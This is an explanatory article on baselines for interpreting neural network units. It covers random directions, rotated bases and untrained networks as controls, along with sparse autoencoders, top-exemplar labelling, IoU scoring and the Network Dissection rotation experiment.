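# Random directions and untrained networks as baselines for interpreting neural network units

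## What units, directions and interpretability scores are

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. They often take one small part of the network, find the inputs that activate it most strongly, and give it a name, such as "curve detector" or "dog snout neuron". Their evidence for the name is usually that those inputs look alike or that an automatic scorer rates the name highly. The more often either would happen by chance, the weaker the evidence is. Researchers can estimate how often that is by running the same procedure on something random, such as an arbitrary mixture of neurons or an untrained network.

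### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, and passes the list on to the next. If the layer has n neurons, the list is a vector, a point in a space of n dimensions, and each neuron is one coordinate of that point. Here is a layer of three neurons with invented activations for three inputs:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Direction (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) |
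|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2.67 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 0 | −0.67 |

The last column is a weighted sum of all three neurons' activations. For input A, the sum is 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1 = 2.67. This operation is called a dot product, and the list of weights is called a direction because it defines a line through the activation space along which every input has a position. Neuron 1 is itself a direction, with weights (1, 0, 0). Anything an analyst does with a neuron, such as ranking the inputs by it, naming it or scoring the name, can therefore be done equally well with any other direction, including a random direction, whose weights come from a random number generator.

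*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word "unit" for any single number that a network computes from its input. A unit can be a neuron, a channel of a convolutional network (one small filter applied all over an image), a direction, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder (discussed below).

Two more directions, (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), are perpendicular to the one in the table and to each other. Together the three make a new set of axes for the same space. Input A, which is (3, 0, 1) on the original axes, is (2.67, 1.67, −0.33) on the new ones. These are the same point, and anyone who knows the new axes can recover the original coordinates exactly, but the individual coordinates now have different meanings. A set of axes produced by a random rotation is called a rotated basis. The original set, with one axis for each neuron, is called the neuron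 basis, or the "natural basis" in the early papers.

Whether there is any reason to prefer the neuron basis depends on the layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words, as a case where there is none. One could apply an arbitrary invertible transformation to all the embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow, and the model would behave identically even though its axes were entirely different. Most layers of neurons differ from this because they contain an activation function, which acts on each coordinate separately. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves input A unchanged in the neuron basis, but in the rotated basis it would replace the −0.33 with zero and so move the point. The neuron axes are therefore special to how the network works, and Elhage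 and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. They mostly keep the word "neuron" for axes of this kind.

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the effect to computer memory. Storing one thing per byte is convenient when a processor's operations work on whole bytes, and an activation function similarly makes it convenient for one neuron to represent one meaningful property. A privileged basis encourages concepts to align with neurons during training but does not guarantee it, so the alignment has to be measured.

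### From top exemplars to a label and a score

The usual route to a label starts with top exemplars, the inputs in some dataset that activate the unit most strongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote the search for them as a formula:

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), e⟩, over all x in a held-out set of images

Here φ(x) is the layer's activation vector for image x, e is the axis of the neuron under study, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. The simplest random comparison replaces e with a random direction v. Szegedy and colleagues did this and judged the resulting images to be as closely related as those of real neurons.

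Next, a person or a language model describes what the top exemplars have in common. For a long time, people did this. For OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller language model. The prompt can be simple. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, describes the early format as a list of tokens (words or pieces of words), one per line, each followed by the unit's activation on it.

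Researchers then score how well the label fits the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that nearly all scores in use compare two lists over the same dataset: how active the unit is on each input, and whether each input contains the concept in the label. The second list may come from human raters, an annotated dataset or a language model. An auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict where the unit is active from the written label alone.

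How well a label seems to fit a unit depends on how one measures the agreement. Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy case of six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active on the first three. The right label is "pet". An analyst who shows raters only the top exemplars is measuring the share of active pictures that fit the label. "Pet" scores 1 on this measure, but so does "animal", because the measure leaves out the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the label by the number that do either. It gives "pet" 1, "animal" 0.5 and "dog" 0.67. With images, researchers often calculate IoU on regions, as the overlap between the part of the picture where the unit is active and the part that an annotator has marked, divided by their combined area.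 Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) mentions one in an image network that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, where a feature is a meaningful property of the input. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones. If each feature has its own nearly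 perpendicular direction, activating one feature looks like faintly activating many others. The network can tolerate this interference if few features are present at a time. No single neuron then corresponds to a feature, and each neuron helps represent many features.

Researchers again disagree about whether superposition is the right explanation. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the wrong one for the image network that supplied the classic examples, and blamed faults in the architecture and weak tools instead. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in a language model's residual stream (the running vector to which every layer adds its output) but not in the neurons. The word "polysemantic" is also somewhat imprecise. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) observe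 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what the analyst counts as one concept.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for getting at features that do not line up with neurons. It is a second, small network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes the activations of a large number of latents, f₁ to fₘ. The decoder holds one direction for each latent, d₁ to dₘ, and adds those directions up, each in proportion to its latent's activation, to rebuild the original vector. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used:

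f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

W is the encoder's weight matrix, b and c are constant vectors that the SAE learns, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these, and the decoder directions, to make the following loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with latent activity and so pushes most latents to zero on any given input; λ sets the strength of the penalty. Take input A from the table, (3, 0, 1), and suppose that b is zero and that two of the decoder directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). Activations of 2.25 and 1.25 on those two latents reconstruct the vector exactly, so all the other latents can be zero. Real SAEs are far larger. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents,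 trained on 8 billion activation vectors.

Researchers then treat each latent as they would a neuron, by collecting its top exemplars, writing a label and scoring it. Many papers call the latents "features". Keeping the terms separate is safer, because a latent is part of the SAE, and researchers still have to show that it has recovered a feature of the original network.

### Why a high score needs a baseline

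Suppose that a neuron's ten top images all show dogs and that the label "dog" scores 0.8. Training may have produced a dog detector, but several more mundane explanations also fit these results.

One problem is that top exemplars are extremes, chosen from the end of a very long ranking. Any unit or random direction has them. If the layer places similar images near one another, the images farthest along almost any direction will tend to be close together and therefore look alike. Top exemplars may also be a poor guide to how the unit responds to other images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, repeat an example in which a neuron responds to images of random static, yet a program that constructs the ideal input for it may produce a plain gray square. They also warn that pictures in general can give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not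 they are faithful.

The dataset can also make a unit look interpretable. If a collection contains many dog photographs, the top images for many different units will show dogs. In text, a unit that only tracks one input word will get a clear label, even though the network has just passed that word along. Labels can also change with the dataset. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list this among the observations that led researchers away from neurons and towards learned features.

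The architecture also gives a layer some order before any learning. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so two pictures with similar textures will produce similar activations even when the filters are random numbers.

The scoring method may also give high scores to labels that are too broad. This can happen when raters see only the top exemplars, as with "animal" above. It can also happen with the popular shortcut of testing a label on a mixture of top exemplars and randomly chosen inputs. If few of the random inputs contain an animal, "animal" separates the two groups about as well as "pet" does. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on either practice alone.

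A baseline measures all these influences together, without separating them. The analyst keeps the data, the number of exemplars, the labeller and the scorer the same, replaces the unit with something random, and records the score. If random objects reach 0.75, most of the dog neuron's 0.8 comes from the procedure, but if they reach only 0.3, something about the neuron needs explaining. Leavitt and Morcos describe the underlying requirement as distinguishing properties of the method from properties of the system, and they ask how many selective neurons one would expect by chance in any count.

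*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses picked out spots in its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because they tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The paper recommends that researchers run interpretability methods on systems known to lack the mechanism in question, and state which kind of randomness they used, since each kind helps answer a different question.

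Replacing a neuron with a random direction in the same trained layer tests whether that neuron is easier to label than an arbitrary mixture of it and its neighbours. Rotating all the axes at once tests whether the neuron basis as a whole matches nameable concepts better than another set of axes carrying the same information. Randomizing the weights, either by using an untrained network at initialization or by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance in each weight matrix, tests whether the result depends on training. With an SAE, researchers can hold the latents' directions or their patterns of activity at random values, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) does, to test whether the score depends on what that part of the SAE would have learned.

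A neuron may score far higher than anything in an untrained network but no higher than a random direction in its own layer. In that case, training has made the layer more interpretable in general, rather than that neuron in particular.

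## Comparing the top images of neurons with those of random directions

Szegedy and colleagues compared neurons with random directions in a 2013 paper now better known for introducing adversarial examples (inputs with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them). Researchers at the time often described a hidden neuron by the images that activated it most, and Szegedy and colleagues asked whether there was good reason to single out neurons in this way.

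### The 2013 experiment

They collected a neuron's top exemplars from a set of images the network had not seen in training. They then ranked the same set by the dot product of each image's activations with a random vector v, which has one entry per neuron, and kept the same number of top images. They laid out each group in a row and judged by eye whether its images had something in common. The length of v doesn't affect the ranking, because doubling it doubles every dot product.

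Szegedy and colleagues first used a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with the 10,000 MNIST test images as the held-out set. Their figures show four rows of images for neurons and four for random directions, each with a short description. The images for one neuron share a round stroke at the bottom, and those for another share a straight diagonal stroke. The images for one random direction share a loop at the lower left, and those for another share a round stroke at the top.

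They then repeated the comparison on AlexNet, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, using ImageNet's validation images as the held-out set. The rows for neurons included white flowers and round green or yellow objects, and the rows for random directions included white dogs and dogs with brown heads. Both sets of rows looked meaningful to the authors.

They concluded that the neuron basis is no better than a random basis for inspecting what a layer represents, and that the meaning lies in the whole activation space rather than in individual units. This counted against the popular idea that a network disentangles the properties of its inputs by giving each one its own coordinate.

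The figures directly support the claim that random directions can have top images that look alike, since a few clear cases are enough to show that this happens. The further claim that neurons are no better is a comparison between two groups, and the experiment measured neither group.

### What the experiment did not measure

Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows themselves, knowing which came from neurons, and used no blind raters. This matters because people find themes easily. The statistician Cosma Shalizi made this point in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), written for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University. Shalizi recalled an experiment in which people given random lists of words found themes such as "related to motel service", and asked how much meaning people would read into a random set of images of the same size. The 2013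 paper has no such row for comparison. Shalizi thought this omission weakened both the original claims about neurons and the criticism of them.

Even a formal test with many raters can have a misleading chance level. In a common design, participants see images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the exact middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% of 1,840 trials for the network ViT-B/32. They could do this by elimination, because the weakly activating images still showed what did not activate the unit strongly.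 Measuring scores against these baselines reverses the published order of the two networks. ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%, but ResNet-50 is only 23 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its own.

Szegedy and colleagues also did not report how many directions they tried or how they chose the rows to print. If someone draws 100 random directions and prints the best four, the figure will look good even when the top images for most directions are a jumble. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) published a similar figure of random directions in *Feature Visualization* and stated that they had picked the examples by hand for interpretability. Even if the four AlexNet rows were a random sample and all four were coherent, this would still happen about one time in twenty if only 47% of random directions had coherent top images. The data are therefore consistent with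 neurons nearly always having coherent top images and random directions having them about half the time.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) later built a numerical score that would have helped with this. The score is the average pairwise similarity of a direction's top five images, measured by a second neural network. They tested this similarity measure against human choices on the task just described. It agreed fairly well with people for the early layers of a ResNet-50, with an AUROC of up to 0.71, and less well for later layers. The score is therefore a crude substitute for human raters, but an analyst can compute it for thousands of directions without knowing which are neurons.

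The experiment also had no untrained network, so it could not show how much of the coherence came from training.

### Why a random direction can produce matching images

An arbitrary mixture of several thousand neurons can pick out white dogs, and one possible explanation is that the layer's activations form clusters of similar images. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) describes image classes as clusters in which the centre is the typical member of the class and the width is the variation within the class that a classifier can ignore.

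Along any direction, each cluster forms a hump, and some cluster has to land furthest out. If the humps are narrow compared with the distances between them, the images at the far end will nearly all come from that one cluster. The ratio that matters is

r = (spread of the class averages along the direction) / (spread within a class along the direction)

where "spread" means standard deviation. The square of this ratio is close to what statisticians call the Fisher discriminant ratio, which *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) uses to describe how easily a linear classifier can tell classes apart.

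This illustration uses invented data with 10 classes of 1,000 images each, roughly the make-up of the MNIST test set. Along the direction, the activations within each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The class averages are r times the expected values of ten sorted draws from a standard normal distribution, which are ±1.54, ±1.00, ±0.66, ±0.38 and ±0.12.

Let Q(z) be the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. A class with average m has, on average, 1,000 × Q(t − m) images above a threshold t. For all the classes together to average ten images above the threshold, t must be 5.42 when r = 2 and 3.36 when r = 0.5.

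| Class | Average (r = 2) | Chance of exceeding 5.42 | Images in top 10 | Average (r = 0.5) | Chance of exceeding 3.36 | Images in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 3.08 | 0.00966 | 9.66 | 0.77 | 0.00476 | 4.76 |
| Second | 2.00 | 0.00032 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.00211 | 2.11 |
| Third | 1.31 | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.00121 | 1.21 |
| Fourth | 0.75 | under 0.00001 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00075 | 0.75 |
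| Other six together | | | 0.00 | | | 1.17 |

Although the direction is not special in either case, about 97% of the top ten images come from one class when r = 2, and anyone looking at the row would name that class at once. When r = 0.5, just under half come from one class, and the rest come from a mixture of classes.

The top class dominates so heavily because the tail of a normal distribution falls faster and faster. At height t, the odds that an image belongs to the highest class rather than the second, with averages m₁ and m₂, are

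exp[(m₁ − m₂)(t − (m₁ + m₂)/2)]

With r = 2, these odds are only 1.6 to 1 at a height of 3 but 22 to 1 at the threshold of 5.42. The two class averages differ by only about one standard deviation, but selecting the most extreme images produces a row almost entirely from one class, so the selection itself can make a direction appear meaningful.

Some of the assumptions make the top images of random directions look purer than they are. For a real random direction, two classes will sometimes nearly tie for first place and share the row of top images, so the average over many directions would be lower than 97%. An analyst who found such a row for a neuron might well call it polysemantic. The top images are also less pure if activations within a class have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

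The number of classes also matters. With 1,000 classes of 50 images, as in ImageNet's validation set, the same calculation puts only a little over half of the top ten in one class at r = 2, because the highest averages are closer together. The row may look no worse, since ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog and a row that mixes neighbouring breeds still shows dogs. The clusters also don't have to match the official classes, because the argument works for any images that the layer groups together. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, described their MNIST rows by the shape of a stroke, not by the digit.

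### How training separates the classes

Training a classifier increases r. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured variation within and between classes in the last layer of image classifiers. They found a pattern they named neural collapse, in which variation within classes shrank relative to variation between them as training went on, and the class averages moved towards being equally far from their common centre and separated by equal angles.

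Their pattern justifies how the illustration places the classes. If ten class averages are equally far from one another and the entries of v are independent draws from a normal distribution, the positions of the averages along v behave like ten independent normal draws, apart from a common shift that does not affect the ranking. Some class will therefore stand out for nearly every v.

A standard measure of collapse also gives a way to estimate r. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) uses the ratio

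Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B)

where Σ_W and Σ_B are the covariance matrices within and between classes, and Tr, the trace, adds up the variances along all the axes. A random direction picks up, on average, an equal share of each total. The ratio is therefore about 1/r² for a typical random direction: a value of 0.25 corresponds to r = 2, and a value of 4 to r = 0.5. An analyst could calculate it before looking at a single image and so predict how coherent random rows will be.

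The separation builds up through the network. Parker, Onal and Stengel (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some collapse in most hidden layers, usually more in the deeper ones. Almost all of the reduction in variation within classes happened in the shallower layers, while the angles between class averages kept growing with depth. For linear networks, which have no activation functions, *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a law under which the ratio falls geometrically from layer to layer. Random directions in a late layer should therefore give cleaner rows than those in an early one.

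The effect does not require labels. In *How deep is deep enough?*, the digits also became steadily better separated over tens of layers in networks trained on MNIST images without digit labels.

Szegedy and colleagues used held-out images, though, and collapse is weaker on those. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports collapse on training images in many settings but not on test images, although larger training sets brought the test images closer to it. So r will usually be smaller for held-out exemplars than for training images, and taking top exemplars from the training set gives both random directions and neurons an easier test. The 2013 paper does not contain the numbers needed to calculate r for its two networks. Under the cluster model, separated classes would be enough to produce the paper's figures, but something else may also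 have contributed.

### When a few directions carry most of the variance

In the model so far, all directions are equivalent, but activations usually vary much more along some axes than along others. Klindt and colleagues found that the variances in their image network follow a power law, with large variances along a few axes and a long tail of small ones.

A random direction has about the same weight on every axis, but its activations depend on each weight times the variation along that axis, so the high-variance axes largely determine how it ranks images. Suppose a layer has 100 perpendicular axes and the variance along the k-th is proportional to 1/k. The first ten axes then carry 56% of the total variance. The activations of two random directions would typically have a correlation of about 0.25 (positive or negative), compared with 0.10 if all 100 axes had equal variance. A layer with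 about 16 axes of equal variance would give the same typical correlation of 0.25.

If the high-variance axes also separate the classes, which training encourages, random directions will look more meaningful than their randomness suggests, because they are all noisy copies of the same few meaningful axes. If those axes instead track something like brightness, the rows for random directions will share that property, and an analyst may overlook or dismiss it. The rows are also no longer independent evidence, so fifty random directions that keep returning to the same few groups of images do not provide fifty separate confirmations.

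Variation can also differ between classes. Suppose all ten classes have the same average along a direction, so that r = 0, but one class has a spread of 1.5 while the others have a spread of 1. That class would supply about 85% of the top ten images and about 85% of the bottom ten. The top images would make the direction look like a detector for that class, even though the class doesn't activate it more than the others on average.

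In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) reported a related effect in a language model, where they also had annotators compare neurons with random directions. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the 1% of sentences furthest from all the others accounted for 48% of the top activations across the neurons. One sentence about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Outliers did not fully explain the coherent patterns, which persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1%, and even 10%, of the sentences. They attributed much of the rest to local clusters. The top sentences of directions that seemed meaningful were close to one another in much the way that a sentence is close to its nearest neighbours, as would be expected if a direction runs into a cluster at the edge of the space.

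### What the top images leave out

Selecting only the highest-ranked images magnifies small differences, so the top ten can be far purer than the rest of the ranking. The next table extends the example to the top 1,000 images, a tenth of the dataset.

| r | Share of the leading class in the top 10 | Share in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 26% |
| 1 | 77% | 42% |
| 2 | 97% | 64% |

Even with r = 2, more than a third of the top 1,000 images come from other classes. Near the middle of the ranking, no class makes up more than about a fifth of the images, and the class that fills the top row is almost absent. A label based on the top ten images would fit those images but misdescribe most of what the direction measures.

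The top images of real neurons can be just as misleading. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) studied how AlexNet, the architecture used in the 2013 experiment, responded to 721,536 training photographs that it had classified correctly. One neuron looked like a monarch butterfly detector because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most (98%) were monarchs. But those 59 were only about 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the dataset, and 72 others did not activate the neuron at all.

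Gale and colleagues also tried the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, and found that over 99% of the images above it were not monarchs. Monarchs made up less than 0.2% of all the images, so even a respectable detector would let through more false alarms than hits. Their rarity does not so easily explain why monarchs were a low share of the images near the top. The neuron seems to respond to some property that is especially common in monarch photographs, common enough that monarchs fill the row of images with the very highest activations.

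A label that fits a neuron's top images can fit much less well further down the ranking. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced a method for labelling neurons automatically, checked its most interpretable neurons on wider samples. The labels matched images from the top 0.1% quite well, but many images from the top 1% and 5% showed concepts only slightly related to the label. Labels for simple properties such as colours held up better than labels for objects. This is partly because a dataset may contain too few pictures of an object to fill the top 5%, even for a perfect detector.

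Human raters have the same difficulty. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the two-image choice described above on 767 units from nine networks. When the two new images came from the very ends of the ranking, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time. For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task harder by taking the new images from the 99th percentile of activations or lower. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, although the reference images stayed the same. The activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, which suggests that the extreme images were not a separate group governed by a different property.

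A unit's top images can also fail to show something important that the network has learned. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a model whose known bias was visible among images with mid-range activations but not among those with the highest. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) warns that a unit's top nine images may show only one of several kinds of input that strongly activate it.

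*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) tested whether networks use lower activations by masking one range of activations at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed. The results indicated that networks use the whole range, although the lowest activations were less important and were mostly associated with general properties such as colours and backgrounds.

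### Are neurons really no better?

The 2013 figures undermine the common argument that a neuron must detect dogs because its top images all show dogs. How much they undermine it depends on how often random directions also give coherent rows of images. Suppose 95% of true detectors and 90% of random directions give coherent rows. Seeing a coherent row should then raise the odds that a neuron is a detector by a factor of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If only 10% of random directions gave coherent rows, the factor would be 9.5, and the row would be good evidence.

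The step from "both look coherent" to "neurons are no better" is much weaker, because a test that nearly everything passes cannot separate good units from ordinary ones. Suppose the illustration also included a neuron that detects one class, with an average activation of 6 for that class, 0 for the other nine, and a spread within each class of again 1. Its ten class averages have a standard deviation of 1.8, almost exactly the same as those of the random direction with r = 2. The detector's top ten images all come from one class, compared with 97% for the random direction, a difference nobody could see in a row of pictures. Among the top 1,000 images, however, the leading class makes up over 99% for the detector and 64% for the random direction.

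The 2013 result is compatible with two different kinds of layer. In one, class information is spread evenly over the whole space, and neurons are no more special than other directions. In the other, many neurons are clean detectors, and the top images of random directions look coherent only because the classes are well separated. Shalizi's reading group came close to this point in 2014, when the statistician Ryan Tibshirani suggested that the top images of neurons might be more typical of their kind than those of random directions. Szegedy and colleagues noted that looking at top images does not explain how the network behaves on other inputs.

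A graded score can reveal differences that the eye misses, provided that the comparison is fair. Klindt and colleagues used their similarity score to test the simplest move off the neuron axes, which is to add two neurons together. For every pair among the 256 neurons in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small photographs, they subtracted the higher of the two individual scores from the score of the sum. A large fraction of the results were negative, meaning that the sum often scored lower than the better neuron of the pair.

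The comparison favours neurons by design, so this result is weaker evidence for the neuron basis than it looks. If the sum and the two neurons were three equally good units, the sum would still score below the better neuron in two cases out of three. Klindt and colleagues also found that the neurons with the highest scores gained least from being combined with another neuron, though part of that pattern follows from the arithmetic, since the calculation subtracts those high scores. The same study clustered the activations and found that the cluster centres gave directions that scored higher than the neurons. Neuron axes can therefore be better than some mixtures and worse than others, and beating random directions would not show that neurons are the best units available.

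In their human tests, Zimmermann and colleagues compared units with guessing, not with random directions. The 80% accuracy shows that people can learn something about a unit from its top exemplars, but the cluster model predicts that they could learn something about many random directions too. The researchers acknowledged that performance above chance does not rule out that the network spreads its features over many neurons.

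The best early evidence comes from comparing how often each kind of direction was interpretable. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues reported that random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than neurons. They gave no count, but considered their experience broadly consistent with the 2013 paper and with a 2017 experiment in which Bau, Zhou and colleagues rotated a layer's axes and found fewer interpretable units.

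## Rotating a layer and counting the units that match a concept

People could not tell from rows of images whether neurons are easier to name than random directions, because the images looked coherent for both. A better test needed a score that a computer could calculate for every unit over a whole dataset. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced such a score and used it to compare the neurons of an image network with random rotations of the same layer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) described the method in more detail and added several checks.

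### How Network Dissection labels a unit

The method starts from a fixed list of 1,197 concepts, which come from Broden (short for "broadly and densely labelled"), a dataset the researchers made by merging five image collections. The concepts include 11 colours, 47 textures and 584 kinds of object. Most labels mark individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to a whole image. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

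Each unit here is a convolutional channel, which produces one activation for every position in a coarse grid over the image. For each channel k, the researchers set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. They then enlarge the channel's grid to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels where it reaches the threshold. This gives an active region M(x) for each image x, which they compare with L(x), the region labelled with concept c:

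IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The vertical bars count pixels. Both sums run over all the images that have at least one label of the same category as c, such as colour or object. In this invented example, the concept is "lamp" and the three images are tiny:

| Image | Lamp pixels | Active pixels | Overlap | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
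| Total | 10 | 4 | 2 | 12 |

The IoU is 2/12, or about 0.17. Using only the unit's best image, it would be 2/5, or 0.4. The full score is lower because it also counts the lamp that the unit missed in image 2 and the false positive in image 3.

A unit counts as a detector if its IoU with some concept exceeds 0.04. If it exceeds 0.04 for several concepts, it counts only as a detector for the one with the highest IoU. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts its detectors cover. A layer with three dog detectors and one sky detector has two unique detectors.

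An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is well above chance, but it is still a generous standard for calling a unit a "detector". Suppose that a concept covers 0.5% of the pixels and the unit is active on an unrelated 0.5%. The expected IoU is then about 0.0025, one-sixteenth of the cut-off. With the same areas, a unit passes once about 8% of its active area falls on the concept.

The tight activation threshold also limits the IoU that common concepts can reach. If a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1 even if every active pixel is correct. For a concept that covers more than 12.5%, it cannot reach 0.04. This helps explain why, when Zhou and colleagues varied the threshold between 0.25% and 4% of activations, more units got labels for general properties such as colours and textures at looser thresholds. Two units that detected paintings and horses at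 0.5% both became detectors of brown. The labels therefore describe a unit's strongest activations rather than everything it responds to.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues took units that people had already found interpretable, showed paid raters 15 image patches for each, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels are therefore most trustworthy in conv5, where the researchers ran their rotation experiment.

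### The rotation control

The researchers considered two explanations for why some units have clear labels. Concepts might appear along most directions in the activation space, so that a neuron is just one of many directions an analyst could have picked. Alternatively, directions that match a concept might be rare, and training might align concepts with individual neurons. The researchers treated the first explanation as the default because of the 2013 result. If that explanation is right, rotating the layer's axes may change which concepts appear but should not change how many appear.

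They tested this on the 256 channels of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of photographs labelled with 205 kinds of scene. To draw a random rotation, they filled a 256 × 256 matrix with independent values from a normal distribution, then used the Gram–Schmidt procedure to adjust its columns one after another until all were perpendicular and had length 1. With the right choice of signs, the resulting matrix Q is equally likely to be any rotation. Each new unit is a weighted sum of the 256 original channels. Its squared weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16, and the largest is usually only about 0.2.

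The rotation loses no information. Write f(x) for the activations of the layer and g for the rest of the network, so that the output is g(f(x)). The transpose of a rotation matrix, Qᵀ, undoes the rotation, and therefore

g(Qᵀ(Qf(x))) = g(f(x))

Multiplying the rotated activations by Qᵀ undoes the rotation, so a network that starts with this step produces exactly the same outputs as the original. Any change in the number of detectors must therefore come from the choice of axes.

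The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that neurons are no easier to name than random directions, at least by this measure. One rotation already gives a sizeable sample of 256 random directions, but Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 (a larger collection of scenes) and on ImageNet. The count fell substantially for both networks. It fell further for the Places365 network, which the researchers attributed to that network starting with more detectors.

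They also tried partial rotations, written Q^α, where α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). In two dimensions, if Q turns the axes by 60 degrees, then Q^0.5 turns them by 30. In 256 dimensions, Q turns 128 separate planes by different angles, and Q^α multiplies each angle by α. For a large random rotation, the weight that a new unit keeps on its original channel is approximately

sin(πα) / (πα)

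This is 0.90 at α = 0.25, 0.64 at 0.5, 0.30 at 0.75 and 0 at 1. The number of unique detectors fell as the rotation grew, as expected if the concepts aligned with the original channels and each step mixed in more of the other channels.

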